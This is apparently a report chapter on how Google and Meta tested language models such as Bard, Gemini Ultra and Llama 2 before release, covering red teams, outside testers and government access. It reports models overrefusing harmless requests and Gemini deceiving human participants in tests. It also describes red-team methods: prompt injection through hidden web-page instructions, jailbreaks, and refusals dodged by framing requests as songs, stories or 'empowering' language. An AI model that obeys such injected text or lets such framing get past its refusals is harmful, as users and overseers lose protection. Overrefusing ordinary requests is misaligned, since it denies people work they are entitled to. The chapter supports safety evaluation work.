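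Google had done the more demanding tests itself. It had tested the system internally for a year, then run rounds of adversarial testing with what it called expert red teamers, "product experts" who deliberately put the system under stress. They found that the model could produce stereotypes about people's gender or cultural background, and that it sometimes failed to answer harmless messages because it could not distinguish them from hostile ones. Google then added filters and techniques to keep conversations on topic, so the version the public used was more restricted than the one the red teamers had tested.

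Two outside researchers objected to this arrangement at the time. Deborah Raji, who studies audits of AI systems, said that people would get a skewed understanding of LaMDA as long as Google decided which prompts to allow. UC Irvine's *Google Has a Plan to Stop Its New AI From Being Dirty* (2022) reports that Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the university, wanted Google to let outsiders contribute to its safety testing. Their criticism seems fair if the purpose was to find faults. Someone who can only talk to the model about dogs will learn whether it stays on the subject, but not whether it would help someone commit fraud. But the restrictions made sense as a way to limit harm from a model with known faults.

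If Google invited academics as planned, the invitations would count as access before release. The later phase was a slow release because anyone in an eligible country could register.

Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became famous in June 2022 for claiming that LaMDA was sentient, was one of the model's internal testers. He worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation, where his job was to test whether LaMDA produced discriminatory language or hate speech (MobileSyrup, 2022). When he took his concerns about sentience to the company, Google's own ethicists and technologists reviewed them under the AI Principles and rejected them. Fortune (2022) names two senior reviewers: Jen Gennai, the head of responsible innovation, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president. Agüera y Arcas had helped to create LaMDA and co-wrote the LaMDA paper.

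Google put Lemoine on leave for breaching confidentiality by sharing information about the project with third parties, according to ITPro Today's *Google Suspends Engineer Who Claimed AI Bot Had Become Sentient* (2022). Most companies would enforce such a rule, but it barred employees who disagreed with the reviewers from taking the evidence outside the company. By comparison, some of GPT-4's outside testers described their findings to the *Financial Times* after the launch.

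Fortune later reported that Lemoine had also told Business Insider that the people building such systems were "blind" to their biases, which he blamed on a lack of diversity among the engineers. The LaMDA paper's figures partly support him. The volunteers who chose which faults to look for were less diverse than the crowdworkers who rated the answers. Of the volunteers who answered a survey about the conversations, 91% had a degree and 62% were white. Of the crowdworkers, 41% were white, 27% were Black and about a quarter had no degree.

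### PaLM stayed inside Google for almost a year

PaLM had up to 540 billion parameters, according to *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024), about four times as many as the largest LaMDA. Google's researchers reported PaLM's performance in the April 2022 paper that announced it, and used standard sets of prompts to measure gender bias and toxic language in its output. Google ran these tests itself, and they were evaluations rather than red teaming.

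Google tested PaLM's abilities on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks written by researchers from Google and many other institutions. The outside researchers had no authority over the test, since Google ran the model and reported the scores.

There is no public evidence that anyone outside Google could use PaLM itself before March 2023, when Google gave selected developers access through an API. The lack of outside access did little harm while PaLM was only a research result, because the public couldn't use it either. But the eleven months between the announcement and the API would have been enough for a thorough outside test, as OpenAI completed its expert testing of GPT-4 in less time.

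### Bard from the "code red" to the launch

ChatGPT's success after November 2022 alarmed Google's leaders. In December they declared a competitive "code red", according to employees who spoke to Bloomberg. These employees said the leaders accepted more risk from then on, reasoning that the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an "experiment".

That month Gennai called a meeting of the responsible innovation group. Google scored its products in several categories to measure their readiness for release. Products still had to score 100% in some categories, such as child safety, but Gennai told the group that others might not need scores so close to perfect. For "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" could be enough for a launch, instead of 99.

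Without knowing how Google calculated the scores, one can't tell how much bias the lower threshold would have let through. Accepting an imperfect score can be reasonable, because no language model is free of bias. The timing is more troubling, because Google was discussing a lower threshold just when it wanted to launch faster. Outsiders had no say in setting it.

Staff testing began early in 2023. By 31 January Google was asking employees to test possible competitors to ChatGPT, including a chatbot called "Apprentice Bard", according to the title of a CNBC report listed in the writer Gwern Branwen's *'LaMDA' directory*. Futurism, citing Bloomberg, puts the number of employees at around 80,000, but the version of Bloomberg's report in Insurance Journal gives no number.

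Many of the testers were unimpressed. One called Bard "a pathological liar". An employee who asked Bard for help with landing a plane found that a pilot who followed its instructions would often have crashed. A colleague thought that its tips on scuba diving would probably get people badly hurt or killed. In February, an employee posted in an internal group that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many of them agreed that Bard's answers contradicted one another or got simple facts badly wrong.

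Google's staff had found serious faults before the launch without outside help. A specialist in aviation or diving might have described the errors more precisely, but the company had already been warned about them.

In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation in which they concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled them, but she said in a statement that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of potential risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who "determined it was appropriate to move forward for a limited experimental launch". The launch was to come with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

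The two accounts disagree about Gennai's role, but both are consistent with the team evaluating the risks, the case going to senior leaders, and those leaders approving a launch. In her statement as Bloomberg quotes it, Gennai does not deny that her team thought Bard was not ready. Google has not published the evaluation, so outsiders can't judge whether the leaders ignored a strong warning or sensibly disagreed with an overcautious one.

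The decision also seems to have followed the procedure Google had described in public. The leaders mentioned in Gennai's statement came from the same three areas as the members of the Advanced Technology Review Council, though she didn't name the council. If the council made the decision, nobody broke the rules by launching over the reviewers' objections.

Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority, and its spokesperson Brian Gabriel said the company was continuing to invest in the teams that applied its principles. Some employees believed that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Others said managers had told the staff responsible for safety and ethics not to get in the way of the new AI products. The responsible AI team had lost at least three members in the January 2023 layoffs, including its head of governance and programs.

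Bard opened on 21 March to people in the United States and Britain who joined a waiting list. Sissie Hsiao and Eli Collins (2023), two Google vice presidents, announced the launch in *Try Bard and share your feedback*. They called Bard "an early experiment" and gave an example of it getting the scientific name of a houseplant wrong. The protections they described included a limit on the length of conversations, a warning that Bard would not always be right and a button for checking answers with a web search.

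These measures are consistent with the conditions in Gennai's statement. The waiting list let Google observe a limited number of users before admitting more. But a warning that Bard may be wrong offers limited protection to someone who asks it about scuba diving because they don't know the answer.

### What the trusted testers did

Google gave some outsiders access to Bard before the launch. On 6 February 2023, it announced in *An important next step on our AI journey* that it was opening Bard to "trusted testers" before making it more widely available "in the coming weeks". *Google Bard*, a reference page by the website LifeArchitect, reproduces the passage. Google planned to combine the testers' feedback with its own internal tests of Bard's quality, safety and factual accuracy. The trial lasted about six weeks.

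The trial was external testing under this report's rule for early users, because Google chose the testers and wanted them to report faults. It is less clear whether it was safety testing. Google wanted feedback on safety, among other subjects, but asking early users for their impressions differs from asking a chemist to find out whether a chatbot would help make a nerve agent. Google published no account of Bard's trusted testers comparable to OpenAI's account of GPT-4's testers, which explained what fields they came from and what they found.

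There is some direct evidence that people other than the trusted testers did the red teaming. *Google insiders are slamming Bard for not being worth it* (Alba, October 2023) reported that, according to Google's representatives, the company had done adversarial testing "internally" before Bard's rollout. The trusted testers may have come across dangerous answers, and may even have looked for them, but Google did not present the testers as its red team, and Hsiao and Collins did not mention them when they announced the launch.

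In the same week that the trial began, outsiders found an error in a promotional clip for Bard, which had wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Google lost $100 billion in market value overnight, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT*. A single astronomer could have caught the mistake in advance. The mistake concerned accuracy more than safety, but Google's internal checks had missed a plain error in an advertisement it fully controlled.

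Outsiders had a larger role after the launch. In July 2023, when the public had already been using Bard for months, Google invited thousands of frequent users to a private group on the chat platform Discord, where they could report bugs and talk to the product team. Almost 9,000 people had joined by October, when Alba described the group. A senior product manager for Bard who was in the group wrote that he did not trust the output of language models unless he could verify it independently.

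### PaLM 2 and the AI Red Team

Google announced PaLM 2 in May 2023 and replaced LaMDA with it in Bard. According to EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, Google opened Bard to everyone in 180 countries and territories at the same time. The "PaLM 2 Technical Report" reported results on toxic language, bias and the repetition of training data, again from Google's own tests.

In July, Google publicly introduced its AI Red Team, a group of employees who imitate attackers. The team looks for security, privacy and abuse risks in AI models and products, while other staff test for safety and fairness. An internal team can know the product better than any outside tester and can attack it all year, but its work does not count as external testing because the team is part of the developer.

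When Google described its red teaming at the end of the year, it mentioned only one exercise with outsiders, a public event at the DEF CON hacking conference in August where more than 2,000 people tested models from several companies. PaLM 2 had been in public use for about three months by then, so there is no clear evidence that outsiders red-teamed it before its release.

Google held a company-wide red-teaming event with hundreds of security, safety and other experts. It also collected feedback from more than 1,000 employees, who came from 39 countries and regions and spoke more than 85 languages. Those are more countries and languages than OpenAI reported for GPT-4o's external testers in 2024. A company as big as Google can find a wider range of people among its own staff than a smaller developer can recruit from outside. But the employees depended on Google for their jobs and could not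 publish what they found. Gemini, in December 2023, was the first Google model that the company described outside groups testing before release.

### Why the review held Imagen back but not Bard

Internal review had earlier stopped the release of Imagen, a model Google built in 2022 that, like OpenAI's DALL-E 2, generates images from written descriptions. Reviewers saw that users could make deepfakes, pornography or violent images with it, and Google at first blocked it from generating images of people, even in internal tests.

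Employees complained about the restriction, partly because other companies' models could already generate people. To find a safer compromise, the researchers generated 20,000 images of human faces and checked whether existing software could detect and block the photorealistic ones. The software worked well, so they began to allow images of people without photorealistic faces. But small internal assessments showed that Imagen tended to give people lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. Google decided not to release the model for the time being, as it explains in its 2022 progress update.

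Internal review worked well in this case. The reviewers found a risk, the researchers ran an experiment that addressed part of the concern, and Google held the model back because of the concerns that remained, even though OpenAI had opened DALL-E 2 to a waiting list that April. LaMDA also went through a slow process, with eleven separate AI Principles reviews by the end of 2022 and further reviews for AI Test Kitchen.

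Holding models back also had drawbacks. A former employee told Bloomberg that before the code red, Google's engineers could find it hard to get access to the company's most advanced models and often started by trying other companies' models. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who had worked on Google's chatbots, saw "some positive changes" in the company's new urgency. Keeping a model unreleased prevents it from harming people outside the company, but it also prevents them from benefiting and limits what outside researchers can learn about it.

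With both Imagen and Bard, Google's staff found faults before public release, and executives then weighed them. Google could delay Imagen with little immediate disadvantage. With Bard, it was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, and executives treated faults that reviewers considered disqualifying as problems to manage after an "experimental" launch. In these two cases, internal review held a product back only when executives were willing to wait.

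Outside testers could not have vetoed the launch either. OpenAI's experts had no such power over GPT-4, and some of the problems they reported remained when it was released. But they gave the public a second account of the testing, and OpenAI knew while preparing the release that they might. No outside testers gave the public a comparable account of Bard. The public learned of the negative risk evaluation in April 2023, about a month after the launch, because employees had talked to Bloomberg.

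## How outside groups tested Gemini

Google announced the Gemini 1.0 models on 6 December 2023. Nano was small enough to run on a phone, Pro was meant for a wide range of tasks, and Ultra was the largest and most capable. Google added Pro to Bard immediately and released Ultra to the public in February 2024. That winter, a few outside groups with relevant expertise tested a version of Ultra. Nearly all the available information about their work comes from Google.

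### Two versions of one report

Google's Gemini Team published the first version of its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), with the launch. It has one three-sentence paragraph on outside testing. According to the report, partners outside Google stress-tested the models to find blind spots on a range of issues, including those in the July 2023 commitments. They used structured evaluations and red teaming, designed their tests independently and periodically reported the results to Google DeepMind. The paragraph leaves out who the partners were, how many there were, which size of Gemini they tested, how long they had and what they found. In a footnote elsewhere, the team promised more details before Ultra became generally available.

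A revised version of *Gemini*, from 2024, describes the external testing in much more detail, but only for Ultra. It covers how Google chose the groups, which subjects they worked on, which checkpoint they received and what they could do with it. It adds that the results went to "governance groups" within Google as well as to the internal team. It still doesn't name the groups or report their findings, and it indicates their number only with the phrase "a small set".

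### Development, assurance and external evaluations

Google divided its safety evaluations into three kinds, according to who ran them and why.

Engineers used development evaluations to improve the models during training. They ran a test, adjusted the training, and checked whether the score went up, a process the team called "hill-climbing" in December. But a model can get better at a test without becoming much safer. If engineers keep adjusting a model until it refuses 200 particular requests for advice on weapons, it may still answer a similar request that wasn't in the test.

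For assurance evaluations, a group outside the development team tested the model at milestones such as the end of a training run. The developers could not see the prompts and received only general conclusions. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes these tests as "arm's-length" and explains that Google ran them on critical safety subjects before deciding on a public release. However, both the developers and the testers were part of Google.

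The two sets of text prompts also came from the same source. A language model generated hostile prompts in 12 languages, starting from examples that human testers had collected and verified. Reviewers filtered and rewrote the prompts, and Google then split them between development and assurance. The split kept developers from training the model on the assurance prompts, but both sets would lack any type of harm that nobody had thought to include.

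External evaluations could fill that gap because the outside groups wrote their own prompts. Google listed red teaming by specialist internal teams as a fourth category, although the outside groups did some red teaming too.

### How the groups worked

Google began working with the groups in 2023 and selected them for their expertise. It drew the subjects partly from the July 2023 commitments, a US executive order on AI and the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed at a summit in Britain that November. The subjects were:

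- autonomous replication, which ARC had tested in GPT-4
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- hacking abilities and cybersecurity
- risks to society, including stereotypes, unequal treatment of different groups, political neutrality, factual accuracy and the spread of hazardous information

Google gave each group guidance on what to cover. The group then chose its own methods, wrote its own prompts and produced its own report. Google employees who had tested Gemini were available to advise.

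By Google's account, the outside groups had considerable authority over the design of the tests. A biologist, for example, could decide which questions would reveal a dangerous ability and which answers should cause alarm, instead of scoring answers to questions Google had written. But Google chose the groups, set the scope of the tests and received the reports. It has not said whether it paid the groups or whether they were free to publish, so it is unclear whether they were independent in Adan and colleagues' sense.

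All the groups tested a December 2023 checkpoint of Ultra over what Google calls "a number of weeks". Some sent prompts in bulk through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers, while others typed into a chat window. Weidinger and colleagues mention that an external programme can require significant investment from the developer, such as computing capacity and engineers' time.

The testers could also change some of the settings that control how the model chooses its words. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picks one. A higher "temperature" gives unlikely tokens a better chance. "Top-k" limits the choice to the k likeliest tokens, and "top-p" limits it to the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. These settings are useful in safety testing because a model that usually refuses a request may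 occasionally comply, and a tester who repeats the request at a higher temperature is more likely to see a rare answer.

### What the limits on access could hide

The groups had black-box access to one finished version of the model, without the weights, the base model or the training data. For most of the testing, Google wanted its safety filters left on. These limits mainly reduce confidence in tests that found nothing, because a harmful answer was still good evidence of a problem.

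The outside groups did not have Ultra's weights, so they could not fine-tune it or examine its internal workings. Like ARC when it tested GPT-4, they could miss an ability that appears only after further training. Google's own red team considered a wider range of attackers, from a determined person without advanced coding skills to experts who could fine-tune the model. The lack of weights matters less for assessing ordinary misuse of a model that stays on Google's servers, since most users can't retrain it either, than for estimating the most that Ultra could do if someone stole the weights.

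The outside groups did not get to test Ultra's base model, the version before fine-tuning. If Ultra refuses to explain how to make a virus spread more easily, a group can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has it but was trained to refuse. A base model has not learned to refuse, so its answers could help settle the question, although GPT-4's testers had found that model's base version hard to work with. Comparing the two versions would also show how much of Ultra's safety depended on fine-tuning, which a clever prompt might get around.

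The outside groups could neither read Ultra's training data nor query it for particular passages, so they couldn't check whether the model had already seen their test questions. Google's own results show that such exposure can raise scores. Ultra scored 87.8% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. After Google briefly trained it further on web pages related to the test, it scored 96.0%, even with one worked example instead of ten. In a safety test, exposure could make a model seem more dangerous than it is, if it has memorised the answers to a chemistry quiz, or less dangerous, if it has learned to refuse the exact prompts in a well-known collection. The groups also couldn't verify Google's statement that it had filtered out high-risk material before training.

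Outside groups mostly tested Gemini with safety filters on, which can hide harmful behaviour in the model itself. If Ultra gave harmful answers to 10 out of 200 hostile prompts and a filter blocked nine of them, a tester would see one failure, but anyone who found a way past the filter could get all ten. Google explained that it wanted the tests to reflect what a user would experience and to cover more than the model alone, which is a good reason to run some tests with the filters on. But Google ran its own content safety tests of the model without filters, so it had a clearer view of the model's behaviour than most outsiders did. Groups that used the API could weaken or switch off some of the filters.

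The outside groups tested one checkpoint. On 6 December, Google was still refining Ultra with fine-tuning and human feedback. A group that reported a fault would have needed access to a later version to confirm that Google had fixed it, and Google does not describe a second round of testing. OpenAI had let GPT-4's testers try several versions.

### The testing came before Ultra's release but after Pro's

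The launch announcement, *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023), said that Bard would use a fine-tuned version of Gemini Pro "starting today". *Google's Gemini AI launches to the public* (Liedtke and O'Brien, 2023) also dates the launch to Wednesday, 6 December. The new Bard was available in English in more than 170 countries and territories, and developers could use Gemini Pro through an API from 13 December.

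Pichai and Hassabis said Google was holding Ultra back to complete safety checks, "including red-teaming by trusted external parties", and planned to release it early the next year. Google released it to the public in February 2024 through Gemini Advanced, a paid version of its chatbot, which it had by then renamed from Bard to Gemini.

The documented testing therefore came before Ultra's release. It can't have ended before Pro's release, because the groups had several weeks with a checkpoint that was at most five days old when Pro came out. Since outside red teaming of Ultra had already begun by 6 December, some groups must have received the checkpoint in the first days of the month or started with an earlier version. Google gives no end date, but December to February left enough time for several weeks of testing before Ultra launched.

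It is less clear whether any outsiders tested Pro before its release. The evidence that they did comes mostly from two statements that don't mention Pro by name. Google wrote in December that external groups "stress-test our models", which included Pro. Weidinger and colleagues write that independent external partners evaluated "Gemini", just after describing a meeting held before the first Gemini release. Outsiders may have tested Pro, but Google has not documented any such testing.

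Google had a reasonable case for concentrating on Ultra. Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini* compares Pro to GPT-3.5, the older OpenAI model behind the free version of ChatGPT, which had been public for a year. Pro was therefore unlikely to add dangerous abilities that people couldn't already find elsewhere. This argument is weaker for harassment and bad medical advice, which don't require an especially capable model. Google's own text tests found similar safety profiles in Pro and Ultra, with harassment and medical advice most in need of improvement. Faults that outsiders found in Ultra might well have been present in Pro too, which people were already using in Bard.

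The groups also tested a different variant of Ultra from the one the public first used. Google fine-tuned one variant of Gemini for developers, which the outside groups received, and another for its chatbot, which Gemini Advanced used. Findings about Ultra's knowledge would probably apply to both variants because they shared a base model, but findings about its refusals might not, since the additional training was different.

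### The other testers of Gemini Advanced

Google organised separate tests of Gemini Advanced, the finished product with its own filters and interface. Some of these testers were Google employees.

| Testers | Employed by Google? | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 164 trained testers from 65 offices in 24 countries | Yes | Red teaming, with more than 1,400 queries or conversations |
| Tens of thousands of staff | Yes | Dogfooding, with 100,000 queries or conversations in the first 14 hours |
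| 120 "power users, key influencers, and thought-leaders" | No | Gave feedback on safety, tone, coding, accuracy and other qualities, some of it in interviews |
| 50 power users, recruited through a vendor | No | Tested the product across a range of areas |
| Security testers, recruited through an agency (number not given) | No | Tried to break the safeguards and looked for security flaws |

The 164 testers were Google employees, though Google describes their diversity and expertise in such detail that they are easy to mistake for external testers. They averaged fewer than nine queries or conversations each, which is enough to sample many subjects and points of view but too few for the sustained work that some of GPT-4's experts did over 10 to 40 hours.

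The 120 invited users resembled Bard's trusted testers, except that Google disclosed how many there were and what it asked them about, which included safety among other topics. Google presents the programme as a way to collect feedback, but because it was for influencers, it may have been partly publicity. Google discloses even less about what the 50 power users did.

The security testers were the outsiders most clearly hired to attack the product. One of their methods was prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the model text containing instructions that its operator doesn't want it to follow. For example, a web page might contain a hidden instruction to reveal the user's private messages, which a chatbot may follow when the user asks it to summarize the page. The testers also tried jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training) and looked for security failures in the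 interface.

Google does not say when these three external exercises took place, so some of the work may have happened after the February launch. It has not published separate findings from any of them.

### The British government's access to Ultra

Britain's AI Safety Institute may also have tested Ultra. Britain had set up the institute in November 2023, and Google and other companies had agreed to let governments test advanced models before release. When Google announced Gemini, The Guardian reported that the company was discussing a test of Ultra with the institute.

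By early February, the institute had access to Ultra before its release, according to The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report. The companies were pressing the institute to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk. No policy prevented them from releasing a model that the institute considered risky. According to Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, defended its approach by pointing out that the companies had agreed to government testing before release.

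The UK AI Safety Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (May 2024) confirms that the institute had tested "a frontier model before it was deployed", but does not name the model. Gemini Ultra fits the description and the timing, but another company's model might too. Google hasn't said whether the outside groups in its own account of the testing included the institute. Weidinger and colleagues mention only that Google had given the British and US institutes overviews of its methods and supported their evaluation work.

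The UK AI Safety Institute could test a model only if its developer agreed. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, criticised this arrangement in May 2024.

### What happened to the findings

Google has not published a single result from the independent groups that tested Ultra. By contrast, the revised version of *Gemini* gives short summaries of Google's own tests for dangerous capabilities:

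- **Hacking.** Ultra solved some entry-level challenges, but struggled when a challenge required longer exploration and planning.
- **Persuasion and deception.** In conversations with human participants, the models sometimes managed to influence or deceive people, but the overall results were mixed.
- **Replication.** Google gave agents built on Pro and Ultra tasks relevant to acquiring resources and improving themselves. On most of the difficult ones, the agents were not close to succeeding.
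- **Weapons.** Google asked 50 hostile questions each about biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Experts then judged how accurate the answers were and how useful they would be to a non-expert. For chemical risks, Google used more than 360 questions with fixed answers. It concluded that the models were unlikely to provide information that would lead to catastrophic harm.

The outside groups worked on three of these four subjects: hacking, replication and weapons. Google's claim about weapons would have been considerably more convincing if a group had reached the same conclusion with its own questions, and the public would have had even more reason to know if a group had disagreed. Weidinger and colleagues write that outside access led to "meaningful insights that would have been difficult to obtain through other means", but they don't describe any of these insights.

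They say the tests themselves are kept private because published questions can end up in the training data of later models, or developers can optimise for the score. That doesn't explain why Google could not publish a one-line conclusion for each subject, as it did for its own tests.

The closest thing to a documented effect of outside testing comes from a separate exercise, in which Google's internal red team worked with outside experts to simulate attacks on Gemini. Early versions were vulnerable to simple jailbreaks and prompt injections, and complied with requests that involved promoting violence, self-harm and dangerous substances. Google used this finding to improve later versions. The outside experts may have helped make Gemini safer, but Google does not separate their findings from those of its own staff.

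There is no public evidence that an external finding delayed Ultra. Google had scheduled time for outside red teaming and said it was waiting partly to complete safety checks. But it released Ultra in early 2024, as it had announced in December, so the outside groups probably found nothing that Google thought required a long delay, though they may have prompted smaller changes.

Google named none of the groups in either version of the report, so journalists had no list of testers to approach for a second account, as Murgia had approached the experts who tested GPT-4. In December 2025, however, Google named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside organisations that had tested its models, including Gemini 3 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

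## How Meta tested Llama 2 before releasing its weights

Meta gave outsiders much more access to its language models than Google did, but usually by releasing them. Its published tests of OPT-175B and Galactica, in 2022, used standard sets of prompts. For Llama 2, which came out in July 2023, Meta described a much larger effort in which more than 350 people, including some outsiders, attacked the model before release. If they missed a problem, Meta could not correct the copies that people had already downloaded.

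### Meta's releases in 2022

Meta built OPT-175B to match GPT-3 in size and performance, so that researchers could study such a model's weights instead of querying OpenAI's API. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) reports the model's results on existing tests of bias and toxic language. In one test, the model wrote 25 continuations for each of 10,000 opening phrases, and software estimated how toxic each continuation was. OPT-175B was more likely to produce toxic language than GPT-3 or PaLM. In a test of stereotypes, it did worse than GPT-3 in seven of nine categories, including gender, race and age.

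Zhang and colleagues acknowledged these faults, writing that hostile prompts were "trivial to find" and calling the technology "premature for commercial deployment". They did not try to reduce the toxicity, because their main goal was to replicate GPT-3, and they limited access instead. Anyone could download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters, but researchers had to request the largest one and accept a non-commercial licence.

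Meta hoped these researchers would measure the model's limitations before anyone put such models into products, which is close to the purpose of external testing. The researchers also had the weights, which OpenAI did not give to GPT-4's testers. But Meta did not describe any tasks for them or any launch that depended on their findings.

In August 2022, Meta followed with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that could search the internet. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the chatbot had safety mechanisms and that human evaluators rated it above earlier chatbots. Meta put it on a public website and planned to keep improving it with data from the conversations there. The public could therefore help find its faults, but only after release.

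In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific text. *Galactica* (2022) reports a toxicity test like the one for OPT, with 5,000 opening phrases, and TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Galactica did better on both tests than the models Meta compared it with. Meta still withdrew the public demonstration within days, but it could not withdraw the weights, which people had been free to download.

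### LLaMA's leak and the senators' letter

Meta was more cautious with LLaMA, which it announced in February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. A week after the announcement, the weights leaked to 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries*. A company that shares weights with a selected group, unlike one that provides access through an API, depends on every member to keep them private.

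In a letter dated 6 June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on a technology subcommittee, complained that Meta seemed to have done no "meaningful risk assessment" before releasing LLaMA. They said that LLaMA's documentation gave few details about testing, apart from technical measurements of bias, and that OpenAI had published much more about GPT-4.

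The senators also compared how ChatGPT and LLaMA responded when asked to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needs money to get out of trouble. ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote the note. The comparison was not quite fair, because LLaMA was a base model that Meta had not trained to refuse anything. But the example supports the senators' broader complaint, since Meta had distributed the model in that state.

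They asked Meta which risks it had assessed, whom it had consulted inside and outside the company, whether it had considered offering an API instead, and whether it could publish something like GPT-4's system card. They wanted answers by 15 June. If Meta replied in writing, the reply does not seem to be public. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, declined to comment to the press but told employees that the company remained committed to an "open science-based approach" to AI research.

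VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak* quotes several experts who defended the release. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, did not consider it "an unacceptable risk", because LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He also thought the release had made little difference, since a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had published a better model, Falcon.

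Meta released Llama 2 six weeks after the letter, with far more documentation of its safety testing. The letter may have influenced what Meta chose to publish, but it probably did not prompt the testing, which had gone on for several months.

### What the number 350 does and does not reveal

Meta released Llama 2, a base model, and Llama 2-Chat, a version it trained further to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. In its launch announcement, Meta (2023) describes red teaming only for the chat models. It says that an initial team wrote hostile prompts to help train them, and that it also commissioned third parties to attack them and find gaps.

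*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the testing. The testers were more than 350 employees, contract workers and people from external vendors. They included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, misinformation on social media, law, policy, civil rights, ethics, software engineering, machine learning, responsible AI and creative writing. Meta also included people of different genders, ethnicities and social backgrounds.

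The paper's section on red teaming does not give the number of outsiders among the 350. Shrivastava (2023), in *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers*, reports that the group included an internal team of about 20 employees, which would leave roughly 330 outsiders. That estimate is shaky because Shrivastava attributes her description to the published report on the model, but the figure of 20 is not in its red-teaming section. The figure may also count only Meta's permanent red team and leave out employees who joined from other departments.

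Some of the testers were almost certainly outsiders, and if Shrivastava is right, most probably were. Neither account shows whether the specialists were outsiders too. They could have been Meta employees, since the company runs Facebook and Instagram and has its own experts on election fraud and misinformation. Its AI red team, formed in 2019, had organised events where hackers tried to get past the filters that remove hate speech and false information from those platforms.

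The figure of 350 does not show how many of the outsiders were independent experts. If most were contract workers following Meta's instructions, the exercise was closer to Anthropic's crowdworker study than to the GPT-4 red team. But if they included dozens of independent lawyers and security specialists, they could have found faults that Meta's staff would not have recognised.

### How a round of red teaming worked

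Meta organised the work as a series of rounds, and Touvron and colleagues describe what happened in each:

1. Meta gave the testers definitions of the categories of risk and a handful of examples of risky conversations.
2. Each tester joined a subteam. Some subteams concentrated on one kind of risk, such as human trafficking, privacy violations or unqualified medical advice. Others concentrated on one method of attack, such as hypothetical questions, misspelled requests or long conversations.
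3. The testers wrote conversations with the model. After each one, they recorded the area of risk and rated its seriousness on a five-point scale.
4. Meta analysed the conversations and used them to train the model further. Testers then attacked newer versions in later rounds.

Dividing people into subteams addresses a weakness that Feffer and colleagues found in other exercises, where crowdworkers kept returning to the harms that were easiest to produce. A subteam responsible for human trafficking can't switch to easier harms such as insults. However, Meta chose the categories, so a risk it overlooked might well have had no subteam.

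Testers found that early versions of Llama 2 gave harmful answers without comment. Slightly later versions produced a warning that the content was inappropriate and then provided it anyway, but Meta reports that the latest versions no longer did this. Testers could get around a refusal by asking for a song or a story with unusual requirements. One tester's most effective approach was to hide a harmful request in language that was "positive, progressive, and empowering".

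All the red teaming targeted answers in English. Testers wrote some prompts in other languages, but the exercise provides little evidence about the safety of Llama 2's non-English answers. English made up almost 90% of the training data, and Touvron and colleagues warn that the model's performance in other languages is fragile.

Meta ran separate tests of whether the models could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The paper's red-teaming section reports only that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". It does not identify who did these tests, what they asked or which version they used, so readers can't tell how expert the testers were or how long they spent.

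### Where testing shaded into training

Meta also had a separate group of trained annotators write hostile prompts, at first with a safe answer to each. After a few thousand of these, the annotators switched to comparing several answers from the model and choosing the safest. Touvron and colleagues call the prompt writing red teaming, though it mainly produced training data.

Meta then measured how much this data helped. Its researchers trained six variants of the model on the same roughly 900,000 examples of helpful behaviour, plus different shares of about 100,000 safety examples, from none to all of them. Variants trained on more safety examples handled hostile prompts better, and their average helpfulness scores stayed about the same.

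Safety training made the model refuse some harmless requests. Cristian Canton, who led Meta's red team, told Shrivastava that a model that refuses everything is "super safe but it's useless". After training on all the safety examples, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests, but it refused far more often on a set of 210 harmless requests that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as one for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

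Meta also used the 350 testers' conversations in training. Their work still counts as testing under this report's rule, because Meta examined the model's answers for faults. But using the same attacks to improve a model and to judge its progress makes the results harder to interpret.

### Counting successful attacks per hour

Meta measured progress between rounds with a number it called gamma (γ). It is the average number of prompts that each tester wrote per hour that drew a violating answer, meaning one that broke Meta's safety rules:

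γ = prompts that drew a violating answer ÷ (number of testers × hours each tester worked)

For the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, gamma (the average number of successful prompts a tester found per hour) fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. A tester went from finding one on average about every 33 minutes to about every two hours and 13 minutes.

Touvron and colleagues call gamma the model's "robustness", which is confusing because a lower value means a safer model. Its advantage over the share of harmful answers on a fixed list of prompts is that testers can change their approach when an old trick stops working, so gamma estimates how much effort an attacker needs.

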